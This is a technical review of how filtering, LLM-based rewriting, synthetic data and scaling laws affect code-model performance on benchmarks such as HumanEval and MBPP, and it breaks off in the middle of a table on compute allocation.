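In the first phase, the model trained on 500 billion tokens from a pool of 400 billion unique tokens of code, with only basic cleaning. The second phase used the 12.5 billion tokens that the classifier scored highest, about 3% of the pool, and went through them four times. The third phase used 5 billion tokens of synthetic code, which the language model Llama-3.1-70B generated using highly scored files as starting points.

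The team tested the model on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which check solutions with many more tests than the originals, and on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 more practical tasks:

| Phase completed | Tokens added | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General code | 500 billion | 14.0% | 27.8% | 10.3% |
| Selected code | 50 billion | 21.3% | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Synthetic code | 5 billion | 28.0% | 42.9% | 19.4% |

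(Elsewhere in the paper, the HumanEval+ score after the first phase is 15.9%.)

Every score rose in every phase, but better data was not the only change. The second phase added training and a new learning-rate schedule, and the third raised the share of Python to about half, which helps on benchmarks written in Python. A smaller experiment isolates the effect of selection. Wei and colleagues continued training the first-phase model on 10 billion tokens, chosen either at random or by one of four classifiers:

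| Continued training data | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 27.8% |
| Random code | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Files rated educational by a language model | 16.5% | 22.2% |
| Files resembling educational code and instruction data | 18.3% | 29.9% |
| Files resembling selected synthetic code | 16.5% | 26.7% |
| Files resembling selected synthetic code and instruction data | 18.3% | 33.1% |

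Randomly selected code made the model slightly worse, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement. The best classifier beat random selection by 9.8 points on MBPP+, or 37 of 378 problems. That gap is about three standard errors, which makes this one of the clearer demonstrations that choosing among existing files can help.

The classifier trained only on ratings of educational value, an approach close to phi-1's, did no better than random selection on MBPP+. The two classifiers that also learned from instruction data did better. Instruction data consists of programming questions with answers, so it resembles the benchmarks more closely than ordinary source files do.

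Wei and colleagues also measured how reliably each classifier ranked benchmark solutions above random code. Classifiers that did this well generally led to better models, and the team concluded that data quality depends mainly on similarity to the intended use. On this view, the filter selected largely for relevance. The results on BigCodeBench also suggest this, since the training phase on selected code added only 2 points there, compared with about 7 on each of the two simpler benchmarks.

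The finished Arctic-SnowCoder model scored 28.0% on HumanEval+, against 27.4% for StarCoder2-3B, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. StarCoder2-3B scored higher on MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which is the same size as Arctic-SnowCoder but was trained on 2 trillion tokens, outscored it on all three benchmarks. The models differ in more than their amount of training data, but these results do not suggest that selection made more data unnecessary.

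### Saving the best data for the end

OpenCoder, a pair of open code models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, was trained on a large, extensively cleaned dataset. Huang and colleagues wrote more than 130 filtering rules, with limits that varied by programming language, and assembled 960 billion tokens of code and related web pages. They also repaired some files instead of discarding them. For example, more than 15% of code files began with repetitive copyright notices, which the team deleted while keeping the code.

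Huang and colleagues compared two ways of removing duplicates. Repository-level deduplication compares whole projects, so it can miss a file that programmers have copied into many otherwise different projects. File-level deduplication catches such copies, and they found that it produced better models and kept the data more diverse. This agrees with SantaCoder's result and helps explain why deduplication is one of the safer filters. When it works correctly, a version of everything it removes stays in the collection.

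For the last 100 billion tokens of pretraining, the team lowered the learning rate and changed the data. The original mixture still made up 84% of the data, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. Most of the rest was algorithmic code, which the team found by searching for phrases such as "def solution". This search worked better than a model-based method. The remaining 4% was synthetic, mainly short functions that had passed tests.

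Huang and colleagues concluded from their experiments with this final stage that quality matters more than quantity late in training. The larger OpenCoder model had already been trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens by then, so the finding does not show that a small, excellent dataset could have replaced the earlier stage. The algorithmic code was also similar in form to the benchmarks, so relevance may again explain part of its value.

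### Scoring every file with a language model

ByteDance used a language model to judge the quality of code files for Seed-Coder, its family of code models. The judge was instructed to give lower scores to configuration files full of fixed values, data files made up mostly of constants, code with little logic and automatically generated code. Gunasekar and colleagues had criticized much the same material when they inspected files for phi-1.

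In March 2026, *daVinci-LLM* reported a controlled test of these criteria. It used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to score code files and remove poor ones, then trained a model for 500 billion tokens. It trained a second model with the same compute and amount of data on code cleaned only with fixed rules.

The score on MBPP rose from 42.4% to 45.8%, while HumanEval hardly changed, going from 54.4% to 54.7%. On a version of HumanEval with more tests, the score fell slightly, from 48.6% to 48.4%. The team suggests that clearer examples matter most for basic programming, which it thinks MBPP tests more directly. The MBPP gain could also be due to chance, since it is 17 problems out of 500, or about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent.

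Phi-1's filter produced a larger gain on HumanEval, but Gunasekar and colleagues compared it with unfiltered code. The *daVinci-LLM* baseline had already been filtered by rules to remove near-copies, malformed files and garbled text. A filter that uses more compute has less left to remove after simple rules have taken out the obvious junk.

The team also tracked 19 benchmarks while its final model trained on 8 trillion tokens. General knowledge scores levelled off within the first trillion, while code and science scores kept improving until about 4 trillion and then slowed. For a model of this size, when more data of the same kind stopped helping depended on the subject.

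At 4 trillion tokens, the team raised the share of code from 9.5% to 11.7% and the share of science from 22% to 33%. Progress in both subjects sped up again, but the team also began lowering the learning rate at that point, which often improves scores by itself. A similar shift near 6 trillion tokens brought only marginal gains. Making question-and-answer pairs 30% of the data helped much more, so the model could still learn after ordinary documents had stopped adding much.

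### Measuring the effect of each file

Star counts, comments and a language model's opinion are all indirect signs of a file's value. Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models*, tried to measure the value itself. In work presented in April 2026, they trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code, then calculated the influence of further files:

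influence of x = L(before) − L(after one training step on x)

L is the model's loss on correct solutions to a set of programming tasks. A file has positive influence if a single training step on it makes those solutions easier to predict. L is based on loss rather than scores because running generated programs after every step would have taken too much compute. Over the course of pretraining, this loss tracked actual scores closely, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.96 on seven tasks. Loss on ordinary held-out code correlated much less strongly with scores, at between 0.25 and 0.54.

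Xing and colleagues scored 20,000 files, split them into a better and a worse half, and continued training a copy of the model on each. In five repeats, the copy trained on the better half scored higher on most tasks. The test had no randomly chosen group, so it does not show how much selection improves on ordinary data. The solutions used to calculate influence also came from the same benchmarks as the final tests, including all of HumanEval, so some of the advantage may not carry over to new problems.

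The scores also changed during training. The rank correlation between files' influence after 20 billion tokens and after 40 billion was 0.56, and between 20 billion and 100 billion it was only 0.26. Rankings became steadier later, with a correlation of 0.69 between 80 and 100 billion tokens. Strongly harmful files tended to remain harmful, while helpful files changed more. A fixed filter is therefore better for removing the worst files than for finding the best ones for every stage.

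A file's influence also depended on the task. Files that helped with HumanEval in Python tended to help with its Java and C++ versions too, but did not clearly tend to help with MBPP, which also consists of short Python problems. Influence on DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks, correlated negatively with influence on all three versions of HumanEval (between −0.11 and −0.38). A filter tuned to HumanEval could therefore discard files that help with data science.

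Xing and colleagues then compared influence with the usual measures of quality. GPT-4o rated about 90% of the files 1 or 2 out of 5 for educational value. Average influence fell slightly as the rating rose from 1 to 4, although the pattern varied between tasks. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a file, was no better than these ratings at separating helpful files from harmful ones.

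These results are a reason to doubt educational ratings, but influence is also a flawed measure. For most of the listed combinations of language and task, the average influence was slightly negative, implying that a typical file made the model worse, even though training on 100 billion tokens of similar files had made the same model much better. The effect of a single training step on one file is a noisy measure of what that file contributes alongside millions of others.

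The other obstacle is compute, since every score requires a training step and a new evaluation. To avoid this, Xing and colleagues trained a small model to predict influence from 20,000 measured examples, and used its predictions to select 100 billion training tokens in five rounds. The resulting model did not do significantly better than one trained on randomly selected code. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the measured scores, and quadrupling the number of examples hardly changed that correlation.

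### What a filter can gain, and what it costs

The scaling law described earlier gives a rough idea of how much a filter can help. Suppose a share w of the code teaches the model nothing, and a perfect filter removes exactly that share. With a fixed budget of D tokens, the model then trains on D useful tokens instead of (1 − w)D, so the data term in the loss, which is proportional to 1/D^b, shrinks to (1 − w)^b times its old value.

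| Share of worthless code removed | Fall in the data term, with b = 0.366 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 83%, the share phi-1's filter discarded | 48% |

The value of b comes from a general text corpus, so these figures are only illustrative. They suggest why filters that remove 5% to 20% of an already clean collection tend to have small effects. A filter can do better if the files it discards are harmful or those it keeps are unusually relevant to the test. It does worse if it discards useful code, as the stars filter probably did.

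Strict filtering also limits how long a model can train without repeating files. Arctic-SnowCoder's best 12.5 billion tokens would have to be repeated 40 times to fill its first phase of 500 billion. A looser filter keeps more tokens but lowers their average quality score. When Wei and colleagues filled the 50-billion-token second phase with one pass over the top 50 billion tokens, the model scored 14.0% on HumanEval+, compared with 21.3% for four passes over the top 12.5 billion. On MBPP+ the larger set did about as well, at 33.6% against 32.5%, so the best cut-off depends on the test.

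Too little variety can undo the benefit of good data. In one set of *daVinci-LLM* experiments, code scores improved as question-and-answer pairs rose to 30% of the mixture, then collapsed at higher shares. The team suspects that the model overfitted, because the code pairs totaled only about 26 billion tokens. There were far more science pairs, and science scores kept rising. After a trillion tokens of more balanced training, the model could be trained on a 70% share without this collapse.

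Selection also cannot add explanations that are missing from the original text. *daVinci-LLM* used a language model to rewrite mathematical web pages, removing clutter and putting the steps in order, and then trained on the same amount of text as before. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 38% to 45%. This gain was about twice the largest one from scoring code files, though the two experiments covered different subjects. Arctic-SnowCoder's largest gain on BigCodeBench also came after its training moved from selected files to newly written ones.

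### Cleaner code without a more capable model

Programmers usually call code good if it is secure, easy to maintain and free of bad practices. A program can fail on all these counts and still pass its tests. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing code with these flaws from the training data changes what a model writes, and whether it also makes the model better at solving problems.

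Improta and colleagues collected 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, each with a description, and checked them with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known faults. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions. Over half of the faults were bad practices, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding, and about a fifth of the flagged functions had security problems. They checked 400 of the reported faults by hand and agreed with nearly 98% of them.

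The team fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on all the functions. It fine-tuned another on a cleaned set, without the flagged functions and without a further 0.84% that had syntax errors. Each model then wrote code for the same 551,641 descriptions:

| Result | All functions | Cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|
| Generated functions with quality faults | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Generated functions with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% |
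| HumanEval pass@1 | 51% | 50% |

Removing about one function in twenty from the training data cut the share of faulty output by 63%. In one example, the model trained on all the data used MD5, an insecure method of turning data into a fixed-length code, while the model trained on the cleaned data used the safer SHA-256. Both functions did what the description asked. The models differed by only one or two problems on HumanEval, which was not statistically significant, so cleaning had no detectable effect on the ability to write working programs.

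This is strong evidence that a model copies the habits in its fine-tuning data. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because HumanEval's 164 problems are too few to rule out a change of a few points, and its short functions rarely involve files, networks or encryption. Semgrep was used to clean the data and to judge the output, so the improvement covers only the faults that Semgrep can detect.

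Fine-tuning on the cleaned data did not eliminate the faults. DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens before the experiment, and 7.09% of the functions it wrote without the extra fine-tuning had faults. Some errors may not have come from copying. The model fine-tuned on all the data often left out the parentheses when calling a function, or wrote an "if" statement whose branches did the same thing, although both faults were rare in the fine-tuning data.

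## Rewriting code with language models: gains and lost variety

Filtering cannot improve the files it keeps, so several teams have used language models to rewrite public code before training on it. The rewritten code has clearer names, documentation and often tests. Rewriting has raised HumanEval scores more than the filters described so far, but it also makes code more uniform. One model's MBPP score fell from 58.7% to 5.6% after training on rewritten code.

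### SwallowCode: two filters and two rewrites

In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) describe SwallowCode, a set of 16.1 billion tokens of rewritten Python. They started from The Stack v2, the successor to the collection used for phi-1 and SantaCoder. They tried to compile every file and dropped the 9.7% that failed. They then ran pylint, which checks Python against common coding rules, and removed files that scored below 7 out of 10, about a third of those remaining.

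The team then used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to rewrite the remaining files twice. The first rewrite followed Google's style guide for Python, with descriptive names, stated data types and a description of each function. The second made each file work on its own, replaced inefficient algorithms and turned trivial snippets into useful examples. When the team combined all the instructions in one prompt, the model often followed only some of them.

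To measure the effect of each step, Fujii and colleagues continued training Llama-3.1-8B on 50 billion tokens. About 8 billion of these were Python code, and most of the rest was Japanese and English text. Only the code changed from run to run, and no code was repeated within a run.

| Code used in training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Files that compile | 37.9% | 31.1% |
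| Files that also pass the pylint check | 39.5% | 33.2% |
| The same, keeping only files Llama rated 6 or higher | 39.5% | 34.0% |
| Pylint-checked files after the style rewrite | 48.6% | 41.1% |
| The same after both rewrites | 54.0% | 48.1% |

The two filters together added 2.6 points on HumanEval, and the two rewrites added 14.5. Chance could explain part of either rewrite's gain, but the combined gain is about 2.6 standard errors, and the model trained with the fully rewritten code was ahead all five times the team tested the models. The result also held for Qwen2-7B, which scored 49.6% after 20 billion tokens of further training with SwallowCode and 39.3% after the same amount with Stack-Edu, code that a classifier had selected for educational value.

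Llama-3.3-70B was far more useful for rewriting files than for rating them. Filtering files by its ratings did not improve HumanEval scores, although rating them took about 80% as much compute as the first rewrite.

Comparisons of quality with quantity should include the compute used for rewriting. The first rewrite took about 23,700 GPU-hours, while each training run took 1,580. For the same compute, a developer could have continued training on unprocessed data for about 750 billion tokens instead of 50 billion. Fujii and colleagues expect that training on unprocessed code would be unlikely to match the results from rewritten code even beyond 100 billion tokens, but they base this on the trend in their shorter runs. Their stronger argument is that other developers can reuse the rewritten data, which spreads the compute used to produce it over many models.

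### CodeAlchemy and the fall on MBPP

In June 2026, IBM researchers Gupta, Prasad and Panda extended rewriting to 15 programming languages in *CodeAlchemy*. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to score code files from 0 to 10, and trained a smaller model to imitate the scores with less compute. They then used gpt-oss-20b to rewrite files, focusing on those that scored 4 to 6, where they saw the most room for improvement.

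The model was instructed to preserve everything the original code did while following the official style of its language. It also had to translate names and comments into English, handle errors, and add unit tests and three or four examples for each function. This produced 112 billion tokens from 45.7 million files. A larger model from the same family rated a sample of the results at about 8, regardless of the originals' scores.

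Gupta and colleagues tested the data on a model with three billion parameters that had already trained on 12 trillion tokens. They continued its training for 100 billion tokens, changing only the data:

| Data for the last 100 billion tokens | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 28.7% | 58.7% |
| Rewritten code | 40.9% | 5.6% |
| Half raw, half rewritten | 30.5% | 60.3% |
| Raw code and short programming problems | 29.9% | 61.4% |
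| Rewritten code and short programming problems | 51.2% | 33.3% |

Rewriting raised the number of HumanEval problems solved from 47 to 67. Scores on CruxEval, in which a model has to work out the input or output of a short function, also rose by 5.9 points for inputs and 3.3 for outputs. CruxEval doesn't require a model to write functions, so the model had probably learned something about how code behaves as well as how to format it.

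On MBPP, however, the number of problems solved fell from 222 to 21, out of 378. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to function names. HumanEval supplies the function's name, but in MBPP the model writes the whole function, and the tests call it by a particular name. One such name is is_Power_Of_Two, which breaks Python's convention of lowercase function names. A model trained on standardised code tends to write is_power_of_two instead. The test then stops with an error because no function has the expected name, even if the code is otherwise correct.

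Fujii and colleagues had already found this problem in SwallowCode. Their style rewrite lowered MBPP scores by about 10 points, and they stopped using the benchmark because it penalised standard naming. That is reasonable if the goal is to measure whether a model can solve the underlying problem. But MBPP prompts include tests that show the expected name, so a model that changes the name is also failing to follow a requirement. A programmer whose other files call is_Power_Of_Two would get the same error if the model renamed the function.

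Capital letters may not explain the whole fall. Gupta and colleagues' model scored 43.4% on MBPP after training on 10 billion tokens of SwallowCode, about 10 points below comparable runs on raw Python. It scored 5.6% after training on the same amount of IBM's rewritten Python. IBM also gave instructions to use names that clearly express a function's purpose, which may have taught the model to replace names that already followed the convention. Counting the failures caused by missing names would show how much of the fall renaming explains.

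The model also did worse in other languages. On a translated version of HumanEval, its score fell from 26.1% to 7.1% in JavaScript and from 29.5% to 23.1% in C++. Renaming is an unlikely cause because these problems supply the function's name, but rewriting may have made the code less varied in other ways. Some of these measurements look unreliable, however, because the paper reports Java scores of both 23.0% and zero for what appears to be the same training run.

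### Restoring variety

Making half of the data raw code fully restored the MBPP score but removed most of the gain on HumanEval, where the model solved 50 problems, only three more than with raw code alone. Similarly, Fujii and colleagues' mixture of half rewritten and half filtered code scored 41.2% on HumanEval, much closer to filtered code (39.5%) than to code after the style rewrite (48.6%).

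Smaller amounts of raw code had an effect too. In runs of 10 billion tokens, Gupta and colleagues added raw Python to a combination of rewritten code and short programming problems:

| Share of raw code | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| 5% | 42.7% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 37.8% | 48.2% |

This table shows a clear trade-off, although the HumanEval differences are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. HumanEval rewards short, well-documented functions like those rewriting produces, while MBPP also requires a model to adapt to irregular conventions.

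A broader mixture reduced the trade-off. In its first version, 30% of the tokens were rewritten code, 30% were developer tasks with answers, such as fixing a bug or moving a program to another language, and 20% were longer conversations between a developer and an assistant. Short programming problems made up 10%, as did execution traces, which record what a program does as it runs. This mixture scored 40.2% on HumanEval and 38.6% on MBPP after 100 billion tokens. Another version replaced some of the rewritten code and developer tasks with raw code, which made up 20% of the tokens. It scored the same on HumanEval and 52.9% on MBPP.

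The short programming problems raise the same doubt as phi-1's exercises. Gupta and colleagues based their templates on well-known benchmarks, then had a model write new problems inspired by real source files. Adding some of these problems to rewritten code raised the HumanEval score from 40.9% to 51.2%, but part of that gain probably came from training on problems in the test's format.

### Six times as many tokens

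Gupta and colleagues also ran three longer experiments of 600 billion tokens, which test directly whether more data helps. Two made five passes over a single kind of code, and the third made one pass over the varied mixture without raw code.

| Data | HumanEval, 100 billion tokens | HumanEval, 600 billion | MBPP, 100 billion | MBPP, 600 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, five passes in the long run | 28.7% | 31.1% | 58.7% | 52.9% |
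| Rewritten code, five passes in the long run | 40.9% | 35.4% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Varied mixture, one pass | 40.2% | 46.3% | 38.6% | 43.9% |

Training on 100 billion tokens of rewritten code led to 67 solved problems on HumanEval, compared with 51 for 600 billion tokens of raw code. This supports the modest version of the claim about quality, at least on HumanEval. On MBPP, raw code did much better in the same comparison, so which data is better depends on the benchmark.

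The longer run on rewritten code solved nine fewer HumanEval problems than the shorter one, while the longer run on the varied mixture solved ten more than its shorter counterpart. Each change is about one standard error, so neither is strong evidence by itself. The difference between the two long runs is clearer, at 18 problems, or about two standard errors.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that variety is more valuable than repeated exposure to the same kind of data. But the varied mixture also avoided most repetition, and models generally learn less from each additional pass over the same text. Training on 600 billion tokens of rewritten code in a single pass would separate the two effects. The mixture may also have changed between the short and long runs, since the team had only about 13 billion tokens of short problems, too few to fill a tenth of the long run without repeating them.

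Later fine-tuning gave better evidence for the mixture. The team took the raw-code and mixture models from the long runs and fine-tuned both on five million Python tasks:

| Benchmark | Raw code, then fine-tuning | Varied mixture, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 57.4% | 63.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 26.1% |

This version of LiveCodeBench has 880 competition problems, so the gap of 6.3 points is about three standard errors. On MBPP, the mixture trailed raw code by nine points before fine-tuning but led by almost six afterwards. This supports the view that the earlier deficit was largely due to conventions, which further training could correct.

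### Weaker rewriting models and poorer files

If rewriting improves data by adding what the rewriting model knows, a stronger model should produce better data. Gupta and colleagues tested this by rewriting their Python files with two small models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They also compared their data with SwallowCode and with Python that Nvidia had rewritten with Qwen3-32B for its Nemotron models. Every run used 10 billion tokens.

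| Rewritten Python | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, with Gemma 3 1B | 32.9% | 57.7% |
| IBM, with Gemma 3 4B | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| IBM, with gpt-oss-20b | 34.1% | 5.6% |
| SwallowCode | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| Nvidia, with Qwen3-32B | 48.2% | 64.0% |

(One passage in the paper gives the Gemma 3 4B data an MBPP score of 33.5%, which is its HumanEval+ score in the table of results.)

Data from Gemma 3 4B produced better scores than data from the larger gpt-oss-20b. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the weaker model followed the style rules less strictly and so kept more of the unusual names. This fits the MBPP results, but on HumanEval the gap is only seven problems, and the highest score came from Nvidia's data, which a larger model had rewritten. The advantage of weaker models therefore seems to come mainly from preserving variety.

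File length is another possible explanation. Files rewritten by gpt-oss-20b averaged about 3,050 tokens, compared with 1,365 for Gemma 3 4B and 800 for Nvidia's data. A run of 10 billion tokens can therefore include about 3.3 million gpt-oss-20b files, 7.3 million Gemma files or 12.5 million Nvidia files, so the models trained on shorter files were exposed to many more different programs. An experiment with a fixed number of source files would show whether this matters.

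Language models' judgements of quality again predicted results poorly. gpt-oss-120b rated the files IBM had rewritten with gpt-oss-20b above Nvidia's rewritten files in 94% of comparisons, but training on Nvidia's files led to much better scores on HumanEval and MBPP. The judge was from the same model family as IBM's rewriting model, but two judges from other developers favoured IBM's files just as strongly.

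The quality of the original files mattered little after rewriting. Gupta and colleagues divided their Python files by score and trained on each group before and after rewriting. On HumanEval, models trained on the raw files reached 26.2% with the low-scoring group and 29.9% with the high-scoring group. After rewriting, the results were 36.6% and 38.4%. In SwallowCode, applying the style rewrite to unfiltered files gave 46.5%, compared with 48.6% for files that had passed the filters. Rewriting can therefore ease the data shortage created by strict filtering, because it makes use of code that a strict filter would discard.

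Developers have begun to use the method in much larger projects. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company JD.com, describes a model trained on about 20 trillion tokens. Its developers rewrote code in a single pass inspired by SwallowCode's two stages. They removed near-copies of the source files and kept only results that scored above 7.

### Model collapse

A common objection to synthetic data is that training on the output of other models degrades a model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that when each new model learns from text generated by the one before it, the models gradually lose information about the original data. They call this process model collapse.

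Rare features are the first to disappear when a model is trained on another model's output. Suppose a programming idiom occurs once in every million functions, and a model generates a million functions to train its successor. Even if the model has learned the idiom's frequency perfectly, there is about a 37% chance that the idiom will not appear. A successor trained only on a sample without the idiom cannot recover it. Over many generations, such losses accumulate and the data become more alike. Models also make errors because their capacity is limited and their training is imperfect, and later generations learn these errors as if they were correct.

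Shumailov and colleagues showed this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. Perplexity on the original test text rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly, although those models also trained for ten epochs instead of five.

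Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually keep old data when they collect new data. They trained series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, loss kept rising. When they added the output to all the earlier data, loss stayed level or fell. Loss still rose, but more slowly, when they used an entirely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one, so the larger dataset was only part of the reason.

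They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If c is the error of the first model, trained on real data, then after n generations the expected errors are:

replacing old data: c × n

keeping old data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times its original value if new data replace the old, but only 1.55 times if the old data remain. Each new batch then makes up a smaller share of the total, so its errors have less influence on the next model.

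This proof shows that the error stays limited, but not that synthetic data are as good as real data. In the same setting, adding more real data would have reduced the error below c. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) makes that stricter comparison by holding the total amount of data fixed. It finds that, in theory, mixing in synthetic data generally does lasting harm unless their share shrinks toward zero. Larger models can suffer more when the synthetic data differ greatly from real data.

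The two sides therefore partly disagree about what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025), a paper about the different meanings of the term, adds that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to stop error from growing without limit, but is not always necessary. When data accumulate, error can remain limited even as the real share shrinks towards zero.

Rewriting code differs from all these experiments because each rewritten file starts from a real one, files are usually rewritten only once, and the rewriting model has learned from data that the new model may never see. The theory above assumes that the generated data contain no such outside information, so it cannot predict whether rewriting will help. Still, the loss of unusual function names resembles the early stage of model collapse, in which rare features disappear. In CodeAlchemy, this loss took only one generation because the instructions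 were designed to remove irregular style.

### Mixtures of web text and synthetic text

The most extensive test of synthetic pretraining data since then, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), used ordinary English text. It trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model rephrased web pages and wrote new textbooks from keywords, an approach close to phi-1's. The study then measured loss on varied text that excluded code and mathematics.

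Training only on rephrased pages was no better than training on the original web text. But in larger runs, a mixture of one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training only on textbooks gave clearly worse results. With one-third textbooks, a billion-parameter model overtook one trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but with two-thirds it remained behind.

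Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but the textbook mixtures showed the pattern the theory predicts. The study covers only one generation of synthetic data. Its web text was also unfiltered, so the speed-up over a well-filtered collection would probably be smaller. Even so, the results support mixing synthetic and human text. As in CodeAlchemy, a more powerful generating model was not always better, since models larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training data.

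The best mixture of synthetic and web text may depend on model size. Kang and colleagues found synthetic text less useful as their models grew, and their fitted curves predict that large models trained only on rephrased text will do worse than those trained on web text. This agrees with the theory that synthetic text harms larger models more, but the prediction extends far beyond the three-billion-parameter models they trained.

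### How much comes from the rewriting model

Rewriting adds material that the source files lacked. In SwallowCode, the second rewrite increased the average length of a file from 548 to 835 tokens because Llama added missing functions, better algorithms and fuller examples. These additions came from what Llama had learned elsewhere. As with phi-1, the number of tokens the new model was trained on therefore understates how much data contributed to its score.

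Fujii and colleagues argue that the gains came from better data, not from copying the instruction-following skill of Llama, the rewriting model, because the rewritten files contain only code. But that code could still have transferred Llama's programming knowledge. They found no close matches with HumanEval, but their check relied on similar wording and could miss a reworded problem. They checked only their mathematical data for benchmark knowledge added by Llama, using a newer test that Llama could not have seen in training.

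Some of the gain does not require a more knowledgeable model. The style rewrite, which mainly changed names, structure and documentation, added 9.1 points on HumanEval, compared with 5.4 for the second rewrite. Much of the benefit may therefore come from explaining and organising what a file already contained. It may also come from making files look more like HumanEval problems.

The source files contribute variety, which is hard to get from a model writing from scratch. Fujii and colleagues chose rewriting over fully synthetic code for this reason. Kang and colleagues' results support that choice, because the same Mistral model produced more useful training data when it rephrased web pages than when it wrote textbooks from keywords.

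Running code can add information that comes from neither the source file nor the rewriting model. Gupta and colleagues ran the solutions to their short programming problems and discarded the problems whose solutions failed, about 28% of the total. They also modified four million programs to log their steps, and collected reliable execution traces from 1.3 million of them. These traces record what each program did, so they do not depend on a model's prediction.

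Training on traces greatly improved the model's ability to predict how a program would run. On a test that measures overlap between predicted and real traces, the model trained on the varied mixture scored 12.1 with traces and 0.75 without them. But the traces did not clearly help the model write programs. Its HumanEval score was 40.2% with traces and 42.7% without, a difference of four problems.

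## Scaling laws for code: what each additional token buys

Most of the experiments on filtering and rewriting changed the code and kept the amount of training fixed. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, October 2025) instead drew all its data from one cleaned collection and varied only the number of tokens and the size of the model. Its results are the strongest measured evidence that code models still benefit from more data.

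### 117 runs on the same code

The team trained 117 models, one for each combination of nine model sizes and 13 amounts of data. The paper gives the sizes as 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, although the largest model in its list of runs has 3.18 billion. The training data ranged from 2 to 128 billion tokens.

Luo and colleagues took their code from the GitHub files collected for OpenCoder, leaving out the synthetic part. They cut back the languages with the most data, reducing HTML from 260 billion tokens to 13 billion. This left 896 billion tokens, enough that no run had to repeat any code. They measured loss on 6.3 million tokens of private production code, after checking that it did not overlap with the training files.

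Loss fell smoothly with more data at every model size, and with more parameters at every amount of data. The team fitted the same formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for ordinary text:

L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

For a model with 6.37 billion parameters trained on 127 billion tokens, the size term is about 0.009 and the data term about 0.037. Limited data therefore accounts for four-fifths of the loss above the floor. Doubling the data would lower the predicted loss by 0.007, while doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.003 for the same increase in compute.

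Returns still diminish, as they do for ordinary text. An extra billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.015 after the first 2 billion, but only by 0.00009 after 127 billion. Halving the data term in the loss takes about ten times as much code, while halving the size term takes about four times as many parameters.

### The Farseer formula

The formula above assumes that extra data helps models of every size equally. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on about 1,000 models trained on web text, mathematics and code. For each model size, they subtracted the loss at one amount of data from the loss at a slightly smaller amount. Neither the floor nor the size penalty depends on D, so both cancel out and the difference measures only the effect of the data. This difference shrank as a power of D, but the exponent depended on model size.

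They therefore proposed a more flexible formula, Farseer:

L = F(N) + B(N)/D^b(N)

F(N) is the loss a model of size N would reach with unlimited data. B and b, which were constants before, now also change with N. Luo and colleagues fitted these functions to their code runs:

F(N) = exp(−0.0047 N^0.239 − 0.8188)

B(N) = exp(62.8936 N^−0.0614 − 14.0414)

b(N) = exp(−0.0209 N^0.1943 − 0.1826)

With these values, going from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss of a 0.2-billion-parameter model by about 0.036 and that of a 3.2-billion-parameter model by about 0.046. The simpler formula gives a reduction of 0.039 for both. Under Farseer, larger models gain more from the same additional code.

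Farseer's average error on the code runs was 0.82%, against 1.03% for the simpler formula. But Farseer has nine constants instead of five, so it would fit the same runs more closely even if it described the true relationship no better. Predicting losses for new models is a harder test. When Li and colleagues did this for larger models and datasets, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50% and the simpler formula's was 2.68%.

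### Three ways to spend the same compute

Luo and colleagues then trained three more models with about 5 × 10^21 operations each, a larger budget than in any of the 117 runs, and divided the compute differently between size and data:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss predicted by simpler formula | Loss predicted by Farseer | Measured loss |
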